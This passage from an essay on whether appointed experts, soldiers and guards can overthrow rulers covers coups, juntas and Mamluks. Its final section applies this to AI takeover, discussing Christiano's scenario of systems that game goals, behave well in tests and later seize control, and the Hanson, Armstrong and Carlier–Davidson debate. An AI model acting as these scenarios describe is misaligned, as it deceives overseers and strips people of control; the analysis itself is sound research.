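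The removals don't clearly confirm the loyalty-competence trade-off. If Zhang Youxia and Liu sold promotions, as the party alleges, dismissing them could eventually produce abler commanders. If Xi was removing potential rivals, he may have used their real corruption as grounds. Outsiders can't examine the evidence. But Li notes that both men were among China's few serving generals with battlefield experience, and The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) describes Zhang Youxia as a close ally of Xi. Xi could still take away Zhang's command, party membership and freedom.

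Earlier Chinese leaders sometimes chose skill over loyalty. In *How the Party Commands the Gun* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Mattingly examined thousands of appointments in the Chinese military. Leaders tended to promote officers with personal ties to them when facing threats at home, and more competent officers when foreign threats were greater. This fits Egorov and Sonin's prediction about insecure rulers, with the addition that a foreign enemy can make incompetence as dangerous to the ruler as disloyalty.

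### Rival forces and what they cost

A ruler can also keep able soldiers but make it harder for them to act together. *Counterbalancing* means keeping rival armed forces, such as a presidential guard or a militia, so that none can seize power alone. The ruler doesn't have to know which general is disloyal, as long as the forces would resist one another.

In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin tested this strategy using data on the security forces of 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. Coups were less likely to succeed where rulers had counterbalanced the army with rival forces, but these forces did not deter officers from trying. In the year after a ruler created a new one, a coup attempt became more likely, because regular officers resented losing money and status to it. Resistance by a rival force can also turn a coup into a civil war.

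A new guard may not make a ruler safer at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and that half of all attempts succeed. His yearly risk of losing power this way is 2%. If a new guard raises the chance of an attempt to 6% but cuts the success rate to a third, his risk is still 2%. It falls to about 1.3% only once the army has accepted the guard and the chance of an attempt has returned to 4%.

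In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a guard regiment that had better equipment than the army. Officers who overthrew him in February 1966 counted the regiment among their grievances. During the coup, the regiment fought for a few hours and then surrendered.

Divided forces also fight worse. Caitlin Talmadge shows why in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), which compares North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq during their war of 1980 to 1988. Rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty, restrict large training exercises, keep decisions to themselves and discourage commanders from talking to one another. These measures make a coup harder to organise, but they also deprive the army of the skills and contacts it needs to coordinate an attack. Ngo Dinh Diem, the president of South Vietnam, used such methods. At Ap Bac in January 1963, a few hundred communist fighters held off a much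 larger government force that had helicopters and armoured vehicles. Diem's generals overthrew and killed him ten months later.

Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, gave his generals more authority when he began to fear defeat in the war with Iran, and took it back when he no longer needed them. After Iran captured Iraq's Faw peninsula in 1986, he allowed more realistic training, promoted more officers on merit and gave commanders greater freedom, especially in the Republican Guard, an elite force originally formed to protect him from the army. In April 1988 Iraqi troops retook the peninsula in about two days. After the war, Saddam put Maher Abd al-Rashid, one of his most successful generals, under house arrest.

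### Chile's economists under Pinochet

Experts who command no soldiers can be more attractive to an autocrat. From the 1950s, an exchange programme sent dozens of Chilean students to study economics at the University of Chicago, where most of their teachers favoured free markets. Back in Chile, these "Chicago Boys" had little political influence. They wrote a long plan for the economy, and sympathetic naval officers had copies when the armed forces seized power in September 1973.

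The new military government did not adopt the whole plan straight away. But inflation was still above 300% in 1974, and in April 1975 the dictator, General Augusto Pinochet, backed sharp spending cuts and gave the Chicago economists control of economic policy. They made changes on a scale and at a speed that few economists in a democracy have matched, cutting tariffs, selling state companies and, in 1981, replacing most state pensions with private accounts.

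The economists who ran Pinochet's economic programme depended on him for their authority. They had no party, no voters and no troops, which may have been part of their appeal to a ruler competing with other officers. General Gustavo Leigh, who headed the air force and criticised the programme, was a much greater danger to him. Pinochet forced Leigh out of the government in 1978.

The limits of the reforms also show that the military was in charge. Soldiers kept their own state pension scheme when other workers moved to private accounts. The copper company Codelco stayed in public ownership, and a law gave the armed forces a share of its sales.

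Pinochet evidently valued the Chicago economists' skills, but he could do without any one of them. In 1979 his finance minister, Sergio de Castro, one of the most influential of the group, fixed the peso's exchange rate. By 1982 the peso had become badly overvalued, and de Castro refused to devalue it. Pinochet dismissed him in April, and the government devalued the currency two months later. The economy shrank by about 14% that year. In 1984 Pinochet tried a finance minister who was more willing to spend and to protect industry, but the next year he appointed Hernán Büchi, who returned to free-market policies.

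Many of the economists' reforms outlasted the dictator's rule, which ended in 1990. Elected governments kept low tariffs and private pension accounts but raised taxes and spent more on the poor. The economists no longer had a dictator to impose their ideas, so their later influence depended on persuading politicians or on laws that were hard to change.

### Engineers in Moscow and Beijing

Soviet engineers were indispensable in the late 1920s, when Joseph Stalin began a huge programme to build factories, dams and mines. Most had trained before the revolution of 1917, and few belonged to the Communist Party. In 1928 prosecutors put 53 engineers and managers from the Shakhty coal-mining district on trial for sabotage. The court sentenced 11 to death, and the government executed five. At the "Industrial Party" trial of 1930, eight engineers and other specialists confessed to leading a secret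 organisation that planned to overthrow the government with foreign help. Historians regard the charges as fabricated.

Some engineers had wanted a larger say in government. One was Peter Palchinsky, a mining engineer who thought that engineers should help plan the economy rather than just carry out orders. The secret police arrested him in 1928, and the authorities announced his execution in May 1929. *The Ghost of the Executed Engineer* (1993), by the historian Loren Graham, describes how he had criticised Soviet projects for ignoring costs and workers' needs. His criticism was often right, but he had no organisation that could protect him.

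In June 1931 Stalin called for better treatment of the older engineers, because industry was suffering without them. But he could still make engineers work without freeing them. Leonid Ramzin, the chief defendant at the 1930 trial, designed an advanced steam boiler while serving his sentence and later received a Stalin Prize for it.

Meanwhile, Stalin trained replacements. The party sent many thousands of workers and young communists to technical colleges, and the purges of the late 1930s opened up senior posts for them. Leonid Brezhnev, who later led the Soviet Union, graduated as a metallurgical engineer in 1935. By Graham's count, the share of Politburo members with a technical education was 59% in 1956 and 89% in 1986.

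These men were not technocrats in the sense that Monti and Papademos were, because they had spent most of their careers in the party and the ministries. In October 1964 Brezhnev and his colleagues removed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, without drawing on their knowledge of metallurgy or textiles. They had the votes in the party's leadership and the support of the secret police, so Khrushchev could not dismiss them first.

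China's top committee had a similar make-up a generation later. All nine members of the Politburo's Standing Committee chosen in 2002 had trained as engineers. Hu Jintao, the new party leader, had studied hydraulic engineering, but he rose because he had run the party's youth league and two poor provinces, and because Deng Xiaoping had picked him for the top leadership ten years earlier. Only two of the seven members chosen in 2012 had engineering degrees. Engineers lost their dominance without any open struggle, as the party promoted people with other training.

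## Soldiers in power: how juntas take over and why most leave

Chile's free-market economists and the Soviet Union's engineers could not resist the rulers who dismissed them, but generals have tanks. In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), the political scientist Samuel Finer asked why armies don't rule everywhere. They have three great advantages over civilian organisations: nearly all the weapons, a single chain of command, and a reputation for courage and self-sacrifice. Finer therefore found it more surprising that soldiers usually obey civilians than that they sometimes don't. By his count, soldiers had intervened in the politics of more than half of the 79 states that existed by 1955. But open military rule was fairly rare and seldom lasted long.

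### What armies lack

Finer argued that armies lack the skill to run a complex society and the standing to make people obey. Soldiers can keep order and build roads in a poor farming country, but a modern economy needs many kinds of specialist that an army doesn't have. Military governments therefore depended on civilians. In early 1961 soldiers held only 7 of the 16 cabinet posts in Iraq, 3 of 14 in Pakistan and 6 of 18 in Spain. The Allied armies that governed Germany after 1945 found it harder to choose a suitable mayor than to replace a broken water main. They had to bring in civilian experts on finance, law and public health, even though the population was mostly willing to cooperate.

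Finer illustrated the importance of legitimacy by imagining a village schoolmaster who has to drag every pupil to school by force, which leaves him no time to teach. A ruler whose only claim to power is superior force also invites anyone stronger to replace him. Iraq, for example, had six coups between 1936 and 1941.

Soldiers who lack the skill to govern need help from civilians, who can refuse it if they regard the soldiers as usurpers. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. The elected government fled, but trade unions called a general strike, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days.

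A lack of administrative skill alone seems a weak barrier to military rule. A junta (a group of officers who rule together) can hire experts, as Pinochet did in Chile, or simply govern badly. Berlin's civilians defeated Kapp because they were organised and agreed that he had no right to rule. Finer therefore expected soldiers to have the most freedom where parties and unions were weak and few people felt attached to civilian institutions. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, reports that poverty is the best predictor of a country's move to authoritarian rule. That supports Finer, but poor countries tend to have both simpler economies and weaker institutions, so the finding doesn't show whether soldiers are held back more by their lack of skill or by their lack of a recognised right to rule.

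### Does professional training keep soldiers out of politics?

Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that professionalism keeps soldiers out of politics. Modern officers, like doctors, have specialised expertise, a sense of responsibility to a client (the state) and loyalty to their colleagues. Huntington thought such officers would concentrate on their own work and carry out the wishes of any legitimate government, so their competence would itself limit their power.

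Finer replied that the German and Japanese armies had been highly professional and had intervened in politics anyway. He thought professional pride could even give officers reasons to intervene. They may see themselves as servants of the nation rather than of the government of the day, or believe that only specialists can judge how large an army should be and what weapons it needs.

Brazil provided stronger evidence against Huntington. Before 1964 its army had several times removed or pressured a president, but had always handed power back to civilians. In *The New Professionalism of Internal Warfare and Military Role Expansion* (1973), the political scientist Alfred Stepan explained why the 1964 coup was different. Brazil's Superior War College, founded in 1949, taught senior officers and selected civilians about inflation, farming and government as well as war. Its staff argued that poverty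 and bad government bred communist revolt, which made almost every policy a matter of national security. Generals who had attended the college were more likely than others to have plotted against President João Goulart, and its graduates designed much of the new government's programme.

The officers Huntington described studied how to fight foreign armies, whereas Brazil's studied how to prevent a revolution at home. Professional training can therefore discourage or encourage intervention, depending on what officers learn. Brazil's army had been strong enough to seize power long before 1964, but the college gave its officers more confidence that they could govern well.

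### Why officers join a coup

A *coup* is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the head of government. Plotters usually command only a small part of the armed forces, so the outcome depends on what the rest do.

Suppose an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds and loses 3 by joining one that fails, compared with staying out. If *p* is the probability of success, joining is worthwhile when

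p × 1 > (1 − p) × 3, which gives p > 0.75

But *p* depends on how many other officers join, and they are all making the same calculation. Even with the same army and the same grievances, a coup will probably succeed if most officers expect it to, because they will join, but the plotters will be on their own if most expect it to fail.

Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain before they have won. They seize the broadcasting station, announce that the whole army supports them and show that the ruler is their prisoner. Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), tested this account with 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He found that success was strongly correlated with the ability to convince others that the plotters were in control and could not lose.

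Geddes describes the same problem as a game between two groups of officers. In each cell of the table, the first number is the majority's payoff and the second is the minority's:

| | Minority acts | Minority stays in barracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority acts** | 4, 5 | 0, −10 |
| **Majority stays in barracks** | 3, −20 | 5, 4 |

The majority would rather stay out of politics, while the minority wants power, but both do badly if the army splits. If the minority moves first and everyone can see it, the majority gets 4 by going along and 3 by resisting. A secret plot by a few officers can therefore win over an army that never wanted a coup. But if members of the majority can't tell whether the minority has moved, they should join only if they are more than 83% sure that it has (4q > 3q + 5(1 − q), where *q* is the probability that it has moved).

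Spanish officers tried this in February 1981, when they took the parliament hostage and expected the king and the rest of the army to accept it. King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders and told them he would resist. Geddes cites evidence that most of the officer corps would otherwise have gone along. One of the conspirators later said that the next time, they should cut the king's phone line. Some officers obeyed the king out of loyalty, and others because his opposition showed them what their colleagues were likely to do.

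### The Soviet coup of August 1991

The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union on 19 August 1991 controlled far more force than the Spanish plotters did. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the secret police. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow.

However, the plotters didn't look like winners. They failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic. He went to the Russian parliament building, where the telephones still worked, and denounced the coup from the top of a tank. The evening news on state television showed pictures of him there. At the plotters' press conference that day, the hands of their nominal leader, Vice-President Gennady Yanayev, visibly shook.

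Some commanders hedged by keeping in touch with both sides, and officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament building, which tens of thousands of civilians had surrounded. Three protesters died in a clash with armoured vehicles on the second night. The next day the defence minister withdrew the troops, and the coup collapsed.

The plotters failed even though they had enough weapons. The crowd could not have stopped a determined attack, but it would have made one bloodier, which made officers less willing to take part. The plotters themselves were also unwilling to order a massacre.

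### The record since 1950

Powell and Thyne began a list of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and still update it. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. *Coups and Regimes* uses their data and counts 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses the same data, places the successes between 1950 and 2024. Plotters succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts in Syria, 7 of 20 in Argentina and none of 13 in Venezuela.

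Officers who expect to fail seldom try a coup, so this success rate doesn't mean that any discontented officer who tried one would have an even chance. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses wider definitions, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters succeeded in 54% of the coups they launched but only 41% of all cases including conspiracies, and nobody knows how many conspiracies stayed secret.

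Coup attempts became less common after the Cold War. Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful* reported in 2016 that a growing share of them had succeeded. Successful coups then became more frequent again. AFP counted ten in Africa in about five years (*Africa coups*, The Guardian Nigeria, December 2025): two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. In Asia, Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government in February 2021.

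Coup attempts failed in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Bolivia in 2024. In December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced that they had removed President Patrice Talon, but the coup failed after regional forces and the Nigerian air force intervened, according to ADF Magazine.

Niger had a successful coup in 2023 and a failed attempt in 2026. In July 2023 the presidential guard, led by General Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained President Mohamed Bazoum. The guard was only a small part of Niger's armed forces, but over the next day its leaders won the support of senior figures across the security services. The army's high command said it was backing the coup to avoid fighting between the forces. This fits Geddes's account, in which officers fear a split in the military more than they dislike a coup.

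On the night of 28 August 2026, young officers attacked the presidential palace, the state broadcaster and the airport in Niger's capital, Niamey. They never gained full control of the radio and television stations. The Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026) reports that reinforcements from the provinces set out too late or met resistance on the way. The presidential guard drove the rebels back from the palace and then retook the air base with Russian help, according to diplomatic and security sources quoted in Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026). The Egmont Institute considers the Russian forces, which used explosive drones, decisive at the air base.

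A military coup clearly requires force, which professors and central bankers don't have. But force doesn't reliably explain which soldiers win. The losing side in Moscow had far more weapons than the winners, whereas foreign firepower helped defeat the rebels in Benin and Niger. Jonathan Powell found in 2012 that armies with larger budgets were no more likely to succeed in a coup. But as McMahon and Slantchev point out, those budgets pay for salaries and pensions as well as weapons, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of firepower.

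Plotters do need some competence, but mainly at conspiracy, which doesn't test whether they can govern. They have to keep a secret, choose the right moment and persuade other officers that the outcome is already settled.

### The guardianship dilemma

Niger's presidential guard was supposed to protect Bazoum. A ruler needs guards strong enough to defeat his enemies, but guards that strong can also replace him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. It seems to get worse as a ruler's enemies grow stronger, because he then needs a larger army.

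McMahon and Slantchev argue that this reasoning leaves out what happens after a coup, when the general who overthrew the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model, each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the two sides' combined strength, and an army's strength is its competence multiplied by its resources.

Suppose the palace defences have a strength of 1 and the army a strength of 4, so a coup succeeds with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth 0.25, and attempting a coup costs him 0.3. Whatever he decides, the country then faces an enemy, and the general gets nothing if the enemy wins:

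| Enemy's strength | Chance that the army defeats it | General's payoff from a coup | Payoff from loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 |

A general rebels only when the enemy is weak. If the enemy is strong, he would probably lose power after seizing it, so a coup isn't worthwhile.

In this model, a ruler who knows the enemy's strength can always prevent a coup. If the enemy's strength is 1, he can keep the army's strength at about 2.2, where the army would not gain by rebelling. This lowers the army's chance of defeating the enemy from 80% to 69%.

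Coups happen in the model only when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who wrongly expects a strong enemy builds a strong army, and the general, who knows the enemy is weak, uses it to overthrow him. If the ruler instead underestimates the enemy, the army stays loyal but may be too weak to win. Officers' expert knowledge therefore endangers the ruler much as that of Weber's officials does, though officers also have weapons.

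McMahon and Slantchev cite studies that found fewer coups during wars, which fits their model. The coups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, fit it less well. In March 2012, Malian officers overthrew their president during a rebellion, complaining that he was mishandling the war. Rebels captured the main northern towns within two weeks. Officers in Burkina Faso staged two coups in 2022 while jihadist groups controlled much of the country.

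In the model, the army fights the enemy no better after a coup than before. Real officers may blame the government for their defeats and expect to do better without it. The political scientist Michael Desch argued in 1999 that civilians have the most control over their armies when the main danger comes from abroad, and the least when it comes from within. McMahon and Slantchev were not sure why the two kinds of danger would have such different effects, but the Sahel fits Desch's argument, since its wars are largely internal and its armies have defied their governments.

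### The slave soldiers who took over Egypt

The clearest case of servants replacing their masters occurred in Egypt in 1250. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub did not trust the free-born troops who had deserted him earlier, so he bought large numbers of boys, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppes north of the Black Sea, and had them trained as cavalrymen. Such soldiers were called Mamluks, from an Arabic word for someone owned. They usually gained their freedom after training but stayed in their master's service. Al-Salih expected them to depend on him because they had no families or allies in Egypt.

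In June 1249 King Louis IX of France landed in Egypt with a crusading army. Al-Salih died that November. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death while his son Turanshah travelled from what is now south-eastern Turkey to take the throne. The Mamluks stopped the crusaders' advance at Mansura in February 1250, and the Egyptians captured Louis in April.

Turanshah gave important posts to his own followers and threatened his father's Mamluks. On 2 May, less than a month after Louis's capture, a group of these Mamluks killed Turanshah. The timing fits McMahon and Slantchev's model well, since the soldiers stayed loyal while the enemy was dangerous and rebelled once it was beaten. But Turanshah's threats might have been enough to cause a revolt even without the victory.

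The Mamluks had won the war, but they wanted a better claim to rule than victory. They first made Shajar al-Durr sultan. After about three months she married a Mamluk commander, Aybak, who took the throne, and a child from al-Salih's family became his nominal co-ruler. Baybars, one of the officers who had killed Turanshah, murdered a later sultan in 1260 and replaced him. The next year, in Cairo, he installed a member of the old Abbasid dynasty as caliph, the symbolic leader of Sunni Muslims, and the caliph formally granted him the right to rule.

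Mamluk rule lasted until the Ottoman Empire conquered Egypt in 1517. The Mamluks kept importing and training slave boys, who filled most of the senior military posts, while their own sons usually had lesser careers. But Egypt had more than 40 sultans in 267 years, and rival officers deposed or killed many of them.

The Mamluks' military skill helped them take power because it persuaded al-Salih to arm them and made them hard to replace. But he also housed them together, gave them commanders from their own ranks and left an heir they had no reason to obey. Other Muslim rulers had used slave soldiers for about four centuries by then. Some lost control of them, including a caliph whose Turkish guards killed him in 861, but many did not.

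### How long military governments last

Mamluk rule was exceptionally long. Geddes compared authoritarian governments that had lasted at least three years since 1946, sorting them by whether a group of officers, a single leader or a ruling party controlled policy and appointments.

| | Military | Personal | Single-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of those that had ended | 8.8 years | 15.1 years | 22.7 years |
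| Share still in power in 1998 | 11% | 16% | 50% |
| Average share that ended in each five-year period | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Change in income per person in the year before they fell | +0.4% | −0.5% | about −4% |

Military governments fell more often than any other type, and it took less economic trouble to bring them down. Excluding governments that lasted less than three years makes military rule look more durable than it was, because most of the excluded governments were military.

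Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), extended the data to 280 regimes between 1946 and 2010, including short-lived ones. About 13% of military regimes ended each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. If the risk stayed at 13%, half of any group of military regimes would end within five years.

But these figures partly reflect how Geddes and colleagues define a military regime, and by their definition one can end while soldiers still rule. If one general gains control over his fellow officers, they classify the government as personal, even if he still wears a uniform. A junta whose leader entrenches himself leaves the military category and raises the average length of personal regimes. In countries where ethnicity is central to politics, they also count a new regime when officers from a different ethnic group seize power.

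### Why officers go back to barracks

Geddes attributes the short lives of juntas to what officers want. Party officials want to hold office, and an ordinary party member who loses it may lose his income too. Most professional soldiers care more about keeping the army united, well funded and free from civilian interference. They join a coup if they think a government threatens the army, but once in power, officers start to quarrel over policy and promotions. When these quarrels threaten to split the army, most prefer to give up power.

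Officers also lose fairly little by leaving power. An officer can return to his regiment with his rank and pension, and nervous new governments have often raised military budgets. In the table of payoffs above, the majority gets 5 when the whole army stays in barracks and only 4 when the whole army rules.

The men at the top have more to fear, but democracy has usually been safer for them than another dictator. Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?* reports the political scientist Alexandre Debs's finding that autocratic successors killed 28 of 203 military dictators (14%) between 1946 and 2004. None of the 51 whose rule gave way to democracy lost their lives. The comparison may exaggerate how much democracy protects dictators, because those who expect mild treatment are more likely to allow elections.

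Armies that began as rebel movements have been much more willing to stay in power. Meng and Paine note in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion are typically very durable. During a long war, a rebel leader has to give his commanders real control to win battles. After they take power, the commanders have good reason to believe his promises to share it, because they have worked with him for years. The officers of a regular army seldom have that history with the general who leads their coup.

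Military rule also leads to democracy more often than personal rule does. By Geddes's count, 31% of transitions from military rule since 1945 produced stable democracies, and another 43% produced democracies that were unstable, short-lived or closed to some groups.

### Argentina, Brazil and Myanmar

Argentina's armed forces took power in March 1976, after months of negotiation over how the army, navy and air force would share it. The arrangement was meant to stop any one officer from becoming a dictator, but it was so complicated that it sometimes paralysed the government. By 1981 the economy was in deep recession. In April 1982 the junta invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims, and British forces retook them in June.

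The defeat came in the one field where officers could claim to be experts. The army removed the president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, within days, and the three services blamed one another. They had little left to bargain with when they allowed an election in October 1983. Two years later a civilian court convicted five former members of the juntas and sentenced two to life in prison.

Brazil's generals had planned more carefully for disagreement. Senior officers chose each new president, no president stayed on indefinitely, and civilian economists ran much of economic policy. Output grew by about 10% a year from 1968 to 1973. The next president, General Ernesto Geisel, began relaxing the dictatorship in 1974, while the government was still strong.

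One of Geisel's reasons was that the army's security units, which tortured and killed suspected opponents, were no longer under their superiors' control. After two prisoners died in custody in São Paulo within three months, he dismissed the regional commander in January 1976. An amnesty in 1979 protected both soldiers and their opponents from prosecution, and in 1985 an electoral college chose a civilian president. The officers who had felt fit to govern in 1964 stayed in power for 21 years, three times as long as Argentina's, and left largely on their own terms.

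The army in Myanmar, formerly Burma, has repeatedly refused to give up control. General Ne Win seized power in 1962 and turned one of Asia's more promising economies into one of its poorest. Soldiers killed thousands of protesters in 1988, and the army ignored the opposition's election victory in 1990. It allowed a partly civilian government to take office in 2011, but only under a constitution that gave soldiers a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block any constitutional amendment. The constitution also gave them control of the ministries for defence, home affairs and borders.

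In November 2020 Aung San Suu Kyi's party won a second landslide, and the following February the army arrested her and took back full power. Civil servants, doctors and teachers went on strike, much as officials had in Berlin a century earlier. The strikes disrupted the government but did not bring it down, and resistance grew into a civil war in which the army lost large parts of the country. In December 2025 and January 2026 the army held elections without Suu Kyi's party, and the army's party won.

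Myanmar's officers have more to lose by giving up power than the officers in Geddes's model. The army owns large businesses, runs its own schools and hospitals, and has fought ethnic rebels since independence in 1948. Its leaders also face accusations of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Myanmar shows that soldiers who stay united and are willing to kill can hold power for decades without governing well or persuading most people of their right to rule.

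### The juntas of the Sahel

The officers who took power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger promised to defeat jihadist groups and restore civilian rule. Mali's junta promised an election for February 2024 and then postponed it indefinitely. In July 2025 its leader, Assimi Goïta, received a five-year term that he can renew without a vote. The military rulers of Burkina Faso and Niger have also received five more years in power.

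Elsewhere in Africa, Gabon's coup leader, Brice Oligui Nguema, won a presidential election in April 2025. In Guinea-Bissau, General Horta N'Tam promised in November 2025 to hand over power after a year. *Guinée-Bissau : un an après le putsch, les militaires verrouillent le pouvoir* (Ndong, 2026) reports that the junta has since put off the elections without setting a new date.

These governments have not yet lasted unusually long. Mali's has lasted about six years, less than Geddes's average for a military regime. If Goïta, Tchiani and Burkina Faso's Ibrahim Traoré escape their fellow officers' control, Geddes would classify them as personal rulers, who have tended to stay in power longer.

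Their military record does not explain why they are still in power. According to the Egmont Institute, Niger was doing much better than its neighbours against the jihadists before the 2023 coup. In 2024 deaths from terrorism there rose by 94% to 930, the largest increase in the world. Jihadists attacked the capital's airport twice in the first half of 2026. The young officers who rebelled in August reportedly came from areas with many jihadist attacks, and their grievances may have included conditions at the front and favouritism in the armed forces.

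Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026) forecasts a growing risk of another coup over the medium to long term. The Egmont Institute thinks Tchiani will probably purge the armed forces and may bring loyal troops back to the capital to protect him, which would leave gaps for the jihadists to exploit.

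## Which part of history resembles AI: employees, guards or conquerors

Pinochet's economists, Niger's presidential guards and the governors of the Federal Reserve were all appointed by someone else. AI systems also start out working for people, but researchers who study AI risk disagree about whether employees are the right comparison. Some think bodyguards who killed their rulers are a closer match, and others point to conquerors, who were never appointed by the people they ruled.

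### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's answer

In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described how people might gradually lose control. AI systems learn by trial and error, which works best for goals that are easy to measure. A system told to reduce reported crime, for example, might suppress complaints instead of preventing crimes. Some systems might also come to seek influence. They would do well in tests because that would earn them more responsibility, and might turn against people only once people could no longer recover control, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster.

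The economist Robin Hanson (2019) replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this was a story about badly behaved agents, a problem economists have studied for decades. Economists have found that agents can earn *agency rents*, gains beyond the pay needed to hire them, when the principal can't see everything they know and do.

Suppose a merchant hires a captain for a voyage that brings in 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 80% of the time if he works hard and 50% of the time if he doesn't, and working hard costs him effort worth 6. If the merchant could watch him, she would pay him 6 for working hard and nothing otherwise. Since she can't, she offers a bonus *B* for a successful voyage. He will work hard if

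0.8B − 6 ≥ 0.5B, which gives B ≥ 20

With a bonus of 20, the captain receives 16 on average, which leaves him a rent of 10 after the cost of his effort. Other captains can't get the job by accepting a smaller bonus, because the merchant knows they would then have no reason to work hard. They could pay her for the job in advance if they had the money. The merchant still keeps 144 on average, compared with 100 if she offers no bonus and the captain doesn't work hard.

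Hanson expects AI systems' rents to grow roughly in line with the benefits they bring. He argues that research on agents has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet still tend to produce modest rents. He suspects that a twelve-year-old king or queen would be better off with abler advisers.

But Hanson also lists conditions that make agents harder to control, including that they are unusual, and so hard to replace, and that they can easily coordinate. Many copies of one AI system might coordinate very well, so this research gives some grounds for concern even if intelligence alone does not.

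### What the models leave out

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the research on principals and agents and consulted specialists. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists are more interested in the opposite case, such as a firm that designs contracts to exploit its customers' mistakes. Most models assume that both sides are perfectly rational, so they can't show what happens as a gap in reasoning ability widens.

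Most of these models also assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows every option open to the agent. Economists make the first assumption because courts do enforce most of the business contracts they study, and the second because they can't calculate the best contract without a list of what the agent might do. In the example, the captain can work hard or take it easy, but he can't sell the ship in a foreign port and disappear.

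Under these assumptions, the merchant would recognise and refuse a ruinous contract, so on average she will do at least as well as if she had hired nobody. The models therefore rule out disaster for the principal from the start.

A few economists have modelled principals who don't know what their agents can do. In one model, an employee can improve short-term results in ways that reduce later profits, and the employer suffers because she doesn't know this. Carlier and Davidson thought there was little to learn from these models, since the harm follows almost directly from assuming that the principal is unaware. Hanson answered that simple models such as supply and demand can be useful, and that ordinary employers are also unaware of much that their employees could do.

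Hanson argues that the burden of proof lies with those who think AI systems will differ radically from other agents. His argument is weakened because economists have not studied many agents who were both far more capable than their principals and beyond the reach of the courts. The research therefore gives little reason to expect either safety or disaster. Carlier and Davidson reached a similar conclusion and added that results in this field often change with small changes in the assumptions.

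Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario did not require unusually high rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents and save them until they had more influence than people. The models would not cover what they did with that influence. For example, an employee who buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer has not earned an unusually high rent.

### Guards who turned on their rulers

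Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, answered Hanson's example with real child monarchs. Edward V of England was 12 in 1483, when his uncle and official protector took the throne as Richard III. Edward disappeared and was probably murdered. In 1629 the chief minister of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed its ten-year-old king 36 days into his reign. Armstrong argued that Hanson's employees behave well because strong institutions punish those who don't, and that we can't count on institutions to restrain powerful AI systems.

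A reader objected that Armstrong had picked cases that suited his argument. A better test would be whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. If they don't, a wider gap in ability may not make delegation more dangerous. Nobody in this debate had the figures. *Killing Kings* (2011), by the criminologist Manuel Eisner, gives a rough idea of the overall danger. It covers 1,513 European monarchs between 600 and 1800. About 15% were murdered, or roughly one murder for every hundred years of rule, but this includes killings by relatives and foreign enemies as well as by advisers and guards.

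Carlier and Davidson suggest that guards who killed their own leaders might resemble AI in many scenarios more closely than the agents in economic models do. A guard controls some of the force his employer would need to punish him, so a contract gives the employer little protection. Christiano imagines a similar problem in a heavily automated army, whose commanders issue an order one day and nothing happens.

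Guards can kill the people they protect without being cleverer than them. In October 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her dead in her garden. Their job had given them the weapons and access they needed. If AI systems resemble guards, the danger depends heavily on what people let them control. It could arise before they are much more capable than humans, and limiting their access might help more than limiting their ability.

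But killing a ruler is much easier than taking power. Other guards killed one of Indira Gandhi's assassins, the government later hanged the second, and her son became prime minister on the day she died. In AD 193, Rome's Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to a rich senator, Didius Julianus. About two months later, Septimius Severus arrived with a larger army and disbanded the guard. Unlike the Mamluks, who were the best troops in Egypt, the Praetorians could not defend what they had taken. A guard-like AI system could therefore do terrible damage without gaining control.

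### Three conquests by small forces

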